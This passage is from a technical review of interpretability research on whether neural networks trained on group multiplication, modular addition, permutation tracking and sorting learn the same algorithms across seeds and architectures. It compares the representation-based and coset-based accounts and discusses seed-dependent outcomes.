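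The paper doesn't apply the method to modular addition. To do so, an experimenter would first have to decide whether the variables are the final answer, the contribution of each frequency, or the quantities that enter the first layer of neurons. If they are the final answer, any two networks that add correctly are equivalent, however they compute it.

The arbitrary choice of frequencies is another obstacle. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no linear map can turn one into the other. Two clocks with different frequencies would therefore look unrelated, and altering unimportant parts of one would never produce a variant with the other's frequencies. A fair test would compare one frequency at a time, after relabelling the numbers as McCracken and colleagues do, and would use implementations from many training runs.

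The method would also treat the disc and the torus differently from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who count the disc as a member of the torus family because a linear map produces it from the torus. Congruity requires maps in both directions, and the best linear map from the disc back to the torus recovers only half of the variation. For the two attention designs, the near-identical discs suggest that comparing the inputs to the first layer would give a high score. Comparing each frequency's contribution to the logits would probably give a lower one, because Zhong and colleagues found that this contribution depends on $a-b$ in one network but not in the other.

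## Group multiplication: one method with different parts

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks called group multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues used this family to test universality because mathematicians can list every part a network could build its solution from. Researchers can then record which of these parts the network used in each training run.

### Rearrangements as matrices

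There are six ways to rearrange three objects, including leaving them as they are. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in reverse order gives CAB, so order matters, unlike in addition. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another member, one member changes nothing, and every member can be undone. The rearrangements of $n$ objects form the group $S_n$, so $S_3$ has 6 members and $S_5$ has 120.

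A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to every member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. If the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle and can be written as a 2×2 matrix. A simpler representation, called the sign representation, assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. Every finite group has a finite list of irreducible representations.

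### Scoring answers with a trace

Chughtai and colleagues propose that a network combines two members $a$ and $b$ as follows, where $\rho$ is a representation and $ab$ means $b$ followed by $a$:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output weights contain $\rho(c^{-1})$ for every candidate answer $c$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The logit of $c$ is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the product:

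$$\text{logit}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, so its matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle matrices, the right answer scores 2, the three answers that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the other two score −1. The sign representation gives three of the six answers the same top score, so it can't solve the task alone, but adding its scores increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

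The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case. Its matrix for $a$ rotates the plane by the angle $wa$, so multiplying two matrices adds their angles, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's logit. Each frequency $w$ gives a separate irreducible representation.

### Which representations each run learned

The main network in the study had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned $S_5$ from 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The traces of two representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. These were the sign representation and the standard representation, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle matrices. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation and two never fired.

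Chughtai and colleagues then trained the network with a single hidden layer and a one-layer transformer on seven groups, using four seeds for each combination of group and architecture. In every case, a few representations accounted for nearly all of the embedding and output weights. The transformers had more parameters than the simpler networks but used fewer representations.

Across fifty further seeds on $S_5$, most runs learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Three other representations appeared less often. No run learned the six-dimensional one, although with only fifty runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Runs consistently learned the sign representation first, but the order of the others varied.

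As the researchers had expected, networks tended to learn low-dimensional representations, but the trend was loose and had clear exceptions. Some runs learned five-dimensional representations when a four-dimensional one would have been enough. The standard representation and its product with the sign have the same dimension, but runs learned the standard one more often, even though the other performs better for the same total size of weights.

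Based on these results, Chughtai and colleagues accept weak universality and reject the strong form. The same method described every network, but the representations it was applied to depended on the seed. Only two of the six useful representations of $S_5$ appeared in their main network, so studying it alone would have missed the other four. This variation is also more substantial than the choice of frequencies in modular addition. Those frequencies are interchangeable when $p$ is prime, whereas no relabelling of $S_5$ turns a four-dimensional representation into a five-dimensional one.

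The evidence for a shared method is incomplete at the multiplication step. For the sign representation, Chughtai and colleagues could write out how the neurons multiply. If $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1, then ReLU$(x-y)$ + ReLU$(y-x)$ equals $1-xy$, so two neurons are enough. For larger matrices, they showed that the hidden layer contains the product $\rho(ab)$ and that removing it ruins performance, but they did not show how the neurons compute it.

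### A different algorithm for the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices, except for the sign. In their account, a typical neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from one particular place to another.

For example, suppose there are three objects and the neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 3 to place 1. Rearrangement $b$ acts first and moves the object in place 3 to some place $i$. Rearrangement $a$ then moves the object in some place $j$ to place 1. The combination makes the move exactly when $i = j$. The neuron receives −2, 0 or 2 from $b$ when $i$ is 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and 2, 0 or −2 from $a$ when $j$ is 1, 2 or 3, so the sum is zero only if $i = j$. ReLU discards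 negative sums, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. If either neuron fires, the combination doesn't make this move, and the output weights favour answers that don't make it. Enough tests of this kind rule out every answer except the right one.

The rearrangements that share a value of $i$ form a coset. The two that keep the third object in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside $S_3$, and combining each of them with the same fixed rearrangement gives one of its cosets. Stander and colleagues found that the input a neuron receives from $a$ or $b$ is almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. They removed the neurons without this property from 128 networks trained on $S_5$, and accuracy stayed the same in 126.

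They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits their own account. For example, the trace of a 3×3 matrix that reorders three coordinates is the number of coordinates it leaves in place, so the trace for $abc^{-1}$ is the number of coordinates that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. A network that only counts these matches will therefore produce logits that look like traces.

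### One account of both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. A set of vectors connects the two descriptions, and the representation's matrices only shuffle these vectors among themselves. For the triangle matrices, these vectors are the three corners, since every rotation or reflection of the triangle sends corners to corners.

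Call this set $\mathcal{B}$. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ in it, and together they give candidate answer $z$ to inputs $x$ and $y$ the score

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'\in\mathcal{B}} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[\,b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is a fixed direction that all these neurons share. The expression inside the ReLU is zero if $xy$ sends $b'$ to $b$, so it serves as the coset test. The output weight $-b^\top\rho(z)b'$ is lowest for answers $z$ that send $b'$ to $b$, so a neuron that fires lowers the scores of those answers the most. The weights are entries of representation matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

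The triangle needs nine such neurons. If the corners have length 1 and their products with $a$ are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2 for every pair of inputs. The three answers that differ from it by a swap score 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the other two each score −1. The trace formula gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for those three and −1 for the other two. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.89 although the neurons never compute a trace, which may be why traces left about 15% of the variance unexplained in Chughtai and colleagues' main network.

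The account also helps explain why runs learn some representations more often than others. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so its size depends on the size of the smallest set $\mathcal{B}$ and not directly on the representation's dimension. The sign representation is an exception that needs only two neurons.

| Representation of $S_5$ | Dimension | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons for a complete circuit |
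|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that this order matches how often the fifty runs learned each representation. The six-dimensional representation, which no run learned, would need more than three times as many neurons as the networks had. But the number of neurons required can't fully explain the results, because some runs learned the second five-dimensional representation although 128 neurons are too few for its complete circuit. Chughtai and colleagues also varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no clear effect on which representations the networks learned.

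### Checking an explanation with a guarantee

To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof that a given network is accurate. They built an idealised copy of the network that follows the formula exactly. In the copy, the right answer's logit leads the next highest by the same amount for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to measure that lead. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the copy's. For any pair where that distance is smaller than the lead, the real network must be right.

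Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, all of them fully accurate, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%. It was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Checking took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the sets of vectors, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. A similar proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. That is only weak evidence against the coset account, since Wu and colleagues had to translate it into a proof themselves and may have made overly pessimistic assumptions.

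In 45 of the networks, the direction $a$ varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Networks with a varying $a$ tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. The account fitted other groups less well, as the same two deviations appeared in 48% of networks trained on $S_4$ and in 78% of those trained on $A_5$, the even rearrangements of five objects.

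Interventions had been less effective at distinguishing between explanations. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the loss fell sharply, and they took this as evidence for cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53, a group with no subgroups that could supply useful cosets (though the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe would still be possible). The results went in the same direction each time, partly because ReLU$(x)$ is half of $x + |x|$. In the formula above, the $x$ terms cancel when summed over all neurons, so switching to the absolute value doubles the remaining signal.

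Both teams studied the same design on the same task, but they disagreed about whether to describe it in terms of matrices or cosets. If each account had come from a different seed, the two would have looked like good evidence that the seed determines the algorithm. Two different published circuits are therefore not enough to show that two networks differ.

The opposite mistake is possible too. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the single-neuron properties that the earlier teams reported, even the networks that the new account didn't explain. Tests of those properties alone would have suggested that every run uses the same algorithm. The evidence for weak universality is therefore strong for what individual neurons compute, but the evidence for how they work together covers only about half of the runs on $S_5$.

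### Why neurons settle on one representation

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend their theory of modular addition to every finite group in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that, from a random start, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate) with probability one. Its weights for that representation also converge to a rank-one matrix, which is a column multiplied by a row. Wu and colleagues had observed the same structure in trained networks.

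The proof requires neurons that square their input, training on every possible pair, and outputs that start very small. It also uses a simplified loss, which real training follows closely only for a limited time. For groups where the order of multiplication matters, He and colleagues don't prove that the finished network gets every answer right, although it did in their experiments.

They prove more about addition modulo an odd number and similar groups, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Initial weights point in a random direction, so no frequency has an advantage on average. As in their earlier theory, a neuron tends to keep a frequency that starts out strong, so each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies. In a wide network, every frequency therefore gets a nearly equal share of the neurons. With 1,024 neurons and seven possible frequencies, that is about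 146 neurons each.

Even coverage also makes the network accurate because the neurons' individual errors cancel. Apart from a constant, the right answer $a+b$ then scores 2, the wrong answers $a+a$ and $b+b$ each score 1, and the rest score 0. The result doesn't apply to Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which kept only a few frequencies.

Higher-dimensional representations have an advantage in this lottery. A representation of dimension $d$ has $d^2$ coefficients, and its squared starting strength is typically proportional to $d$. In He and colleagues' experiments on $S_4$, more neurons settled on the higher-dimensional representations. In Chughtai and colleagues' fifty runs on $S_5$, the one-dimensional sign representation was among the most common. Both results can hold because He and colleagues counted neurons, while Chughtai and colleagues counted runs, and a representation can appear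 in most runs even if it occupies only a few neurons in each. The six-dimensional representation never appeared in the fifty runs, which is harder to reconcile with a preference for high dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues used weight decay, less data and ReLU neurons, so the preferred representations may depend on the training setup as well as on the group.

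## Tracking permutations: two algorithms chosen by chance

Chughtai, Stander, Wu and their colleagues studied networks that combine two permutations into one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to combine as many as 100. A network can divide this work between its layers in more than one way, and runs with the same training recipe divided it differently.

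### A hundred reshuffles in a row

Each input is a sequence of actions, Li and colleagues' term for reshuffles of three or five objects. After every action, the model has to predict the state, which is the current order of the objects. The researchers generated a million random sequences of 100 actions and kept a tenth for analysis. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M in most experiments, but also used GPT-2 and trained some models from scratch.

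Like tracking permutations, playing a game, running a program and following a story all involve keeping track of a state as it changes. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that any problem in the class NC¹ can be translated into a sequence of reshuffles of five or more objects. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, such as evaluating a true-or-false formula or simulating a machine with a fixed number of states. The theorem shows only that the translation is possible, so a network trained on one of these problems needn't use it.

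### Combining actions in pairs

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four actions:

| Action | Order afterwards | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two | BAC | Odd |
| 2. Swap the last two | BCA | Odd |
| 3. Swap the first and last | ACB | Odd |
| 4. Move the last to the front | BAC | Even |

An action is odd if it amounts to an odd number of swaps. Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps, so it is even.

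A model that applied one action per layer would need 99 layers for 100 actions, and Pythia-160M has 12. The associative algorithm needs far fewer because it groups the actions, just as (2 × 3) × (4 × 5) gives the same result as multiplying from left to right:

1. In the first layer, position 2 combines actions 1 and 2 into "move the first to the end". At the same time, position 4 combines actions 3 and 4 into "swap the last two".
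2. In the second layer, position 4 reads the result from position 2 and combines it with its own. Moving the first object to the end turns ABC into BCA, and swapping the last two then gives BAC.

Every position does this in parallel, because the model has to give an answer after each action. If $h_{t,l}$ is the combined action stored at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\cdot h_{t,\,l-1}$$

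where the action on the left happens first. A position looks back one place in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third, and it keeps its value once there is nothing further back to read. The stretch it covers doubles with each layer, so a sequence of length $n$ needs about $\log_2 n$ layers, or seven for 100 actions.

The parity-associative algorithm starts with a shortcut:

1. In the early layers, the model works out whether the number of odd actions is odd or even. This is the parity of the state. There are three odd actions in the example, so the final order must be BAC, ACB or CBA.
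2. The model then combines actions in pairs, as before, to choose among the orders that are left.

Computing parity takes a fixed number of layers however long the sequence is, because parity doesn't depend on the order of the actions. The remaining task is to choose between three pairs of orders, each with one odd and one even member. The pairing varied between runs. One possible pairing groups orders that end in the same object. In the example that object is C, and the only odd order ending in C is BAC.

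Li and colleagues leave open how the model combines these partial answers. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that, for three objects, parity is the only partial summary of a stretch of actions that can be combined with the summary of the next stretch. Knowing which object each stretch leaves last isn't enough, so the second step must also use parity or keep more information about the actions. This may be one reason why the second step seemed brittle in trained models.

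### Telling the algorithms apart

To see how information travels, Li and colleagues paired each sequence with a corrupted one that differed only in its first action. They ran the model on the corrupted sequence, replaced the residual stream at the first few positions of one layer with its values from the clean run, and checked whether this restored the clean answer.

In the associative algorithm, the number of positions the experimenter has to restore grows exponentially with depth. In the four-action example, restoring position 1 is enough before the first layer. After that layer, position 4 is about to read the first action's effect from position 2, so the experimenter has to restore both positions 1 and 2. After the second layer, position 4 holds the corrupted answer, so only restoring all four positions helps.

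The parity-associative algorithm gives the same pattern when the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity. When their parities differ, the last position picks up the wrong parity in the early layers. Restoring the earlier positions in later layers can then recover the rest of the answer but not its parity. The patched models did give answers of the wrong parity.

The other test used probes, small classifiers trained to read the state or its parity from the residual stream. In both algorithms, the share of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, parity became readable much earlier than the state. Around the second layer, probes for three objects gave the right state a probability of about a third, as expected if the residual stream encoded only the parity. In associative models, parity became readable no earlier than the state,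 and in some it was never linearly readable. The two tests always identified the same algorithm for a given model.

The models also differed in their attention heads. Parity-associative models had early heads that attended mainly to odd actions. With three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd actions at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

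Li and colleagues warn that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm, so a model could pass the tests and still differ in detail from the algorithm. The two algorithms also share the pairwise step, so at a coarse level they are the same method, except that one adds a shortcut.

### How often each algorithm appears

Both algorithms appeared even when the only difference between runs was the order of the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues used up to 12 data orders, several model sizes and two model families:

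| Model | From scratch | Pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Roughly even split | Roughly even split |
| Pythia | Mostly parity-associative | Mostly associative |

Size made little difference. The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode position and whether attention and MLP layers run in parallel, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. The shares are also imprecise. If 12 runs split evenly, the true share of either algorithm could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

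The runs diverge early in training. Associative models improve at parity and state together, while parity-associative models learn parity for the full 100 actions before they learn the state. In five GPT-2 runs, the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages. All five runs could handle 25 actions, and the difference appeared at 50, when two became associative and three became parity-associative.

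Because the difference appears so early, Li and colleagues classified the runs in these counts after 10,000 training steps, by how accuracy fell as sequences got longer. The counts are therefore based on behaviour, and the patching and probing results are the evidence that this behaviour reflects different computations.

A run that learns parity first may also get no further. Zhang and Li trained small transformers, with three or four layers in the main experiments, on sequences of 100 actions. Four objects have 24 possible orders, 12 of each parity. The models tracked the exact order for a short stretch at the start of the sequence. After that, they got the parity right more than 99.7% of the time but the order right only about one time in 12, as expected from guessing among the 12 orders with the correct parity. After five million updates, one run still tracked the exact order for only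 the first nine actions. Pairwise combination needs seven layers for 100 actions, so having too few layers may explain part of this failure.

In some settings, even whether a model learns parity depends on the seed. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to track five objects without writing out intermediate steps. The models learned parity with six of eight seeds at length 32 and with five of eight at length 64. Of the 30 runs at five lengths, all but one either clearly learned parity or clearly did not.

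### Different behaviour on longer sequences

Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length they trained on, but accuracy dropped steeply beyond it. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on parity and state fell below 98% at the same length in associative models, whereas accuracy on state fell below 98% first in parity-associative models. Associative models also trained faster, reached a lower loss, and were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

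This makes permutation tracking the clearest case of seed dependence so far. The choice between clock and pizza networks depends mainly on architecture, and the frequencies that differ between seeds are interchangeable. In permutation tracking, models trained with the same recipe learn different procedures depending on the seed. Researchers can distinguish these procedures through interventions, and which one a model learns affects how well it handles new inputs. A researcher who tested only sequences of the training length could miss the difference.

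Something similar happens when small transformers learn to sort numbers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights. Their models had two layers with one head each and learned to sort lists of 16 numbers. Removing the second attention layer either left accuracy perfect or reduced it to about zero, depending on the seed. The models that needed both attention layers could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, while the others could not.

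The reason seems to be how closely the numbers are spaced. Sixteen numbers from a large range are usually far apart, but longer lists contain many that are close together. Models that used only the first attention layer failed on consecutive numbers even in short lists. In the two-stage models, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows its search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a chosen number, the model nearly always output that number.

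When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the models that relied on one attention layer did better on long lists than those that used both. The more elaborate circuit therefore isn't always the more reliable one.

### Steering a run to one algorithm

Li and colleagues could also control which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tend towards the associative one. Adding a parity objective to an early layer had the same effect.

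To push models the other way, the researchers generated documents whose "words" were reshuffles of three objects. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic made certain reshuffles more likely. Models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always became associative, and a second set of topics gave the same result. Training first on documents made of random reshuffles didn't change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so extra training on the same vocabulary can't explain the effect. The reason topics lead models to the associative algorithm is less clear.

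In the sorting models, Gatmiry and colleagues steered the outcome by changing the scale of the initial weights in different layers. The training data can also affect the outcome. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a simplified form of training in a shallow transformer that has to copy the token after a trigger. The model learns an induction head if the distances between triggers vary enough. Otherwise it learns a shortcut based on position, which fails when the trigger appears somewhere new.

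### From synthetic sequences to ordinary language

Most of this evidence comes from artificial sequences, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same algorithms elsewhere. They tried one version in words, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3". A pretrained Pythia-160M appeared to use the parity-associative algorithm and one trained from scratch appeared to use the associative algorithm, the reverse of the usual result with artificial sequences. The wording may have changed the preference, but two models are too few to rule out chance.

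Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama keeps a full record of the boxes as it reads. They also tested whether it updates the contents of the box it is asked about layer by layer. If it did, a probe should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but they saw no such order.

They suspect the model can avoid tracking because the instructions name the objects it has to output. An instruction like "Swap positions 2 and 3" names no objects, so the model has to work out which ones are there. The two algorithms may therefore be more relevant to tasks that refer to things by position, but nobody has shown that yet.

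### Scores that fall into two clusters

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition, enough to show the whole spread of results across seeds. They tested the models on longer problems than those used in training. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one.

The same happened with models that learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first auxiliary verb. For "The dog that can bark will eat", only moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can bark eat?" On such sentences, most of the 80 six-layer models followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but some followed the other and scored 0%. The scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster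 around 70%.

Averaging across runs can hide this difference. If seven in ten runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 70%, the same as if every run applied the rule inconsistently and scored 70%. Averages of internal measurements have the same problem. The mean of the two parity-head scores, 90.1% and 3.3%, is 46.7%, which is far from either model's score.

A single run shows only one of the clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that the chance of success can rise gradually with model size while the most common score jumps. In studies with one run per model size, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, a sudden change between two sizes may therefore mean only that the runs came from different clusters.

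The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so they are not just a product of strict scoring. Training loss can still fail to reveal them. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then trained the models further. Training loss formed one smooth cluster, but scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, formed two in the half-billion-parameter model when a tenth of the data came from MMLU. The models in the low cluster failed to answer in the required format, so the split did not mainly reflect differences in knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no such low cluster with the same data mix.

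Two clusters of scores don't have to mean exactly two algorithms. Looking inside the models can help identify which algorithm each one uses. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 270 transformers that check strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one that only counts brackets and one that also checks whether they nest properly. A model's attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule it would follow on new ones. But ablations showed that some of the attention heads that signalled the nesting rule worked against it, so a head can help identify a run's algorithm without helping to carry it out.
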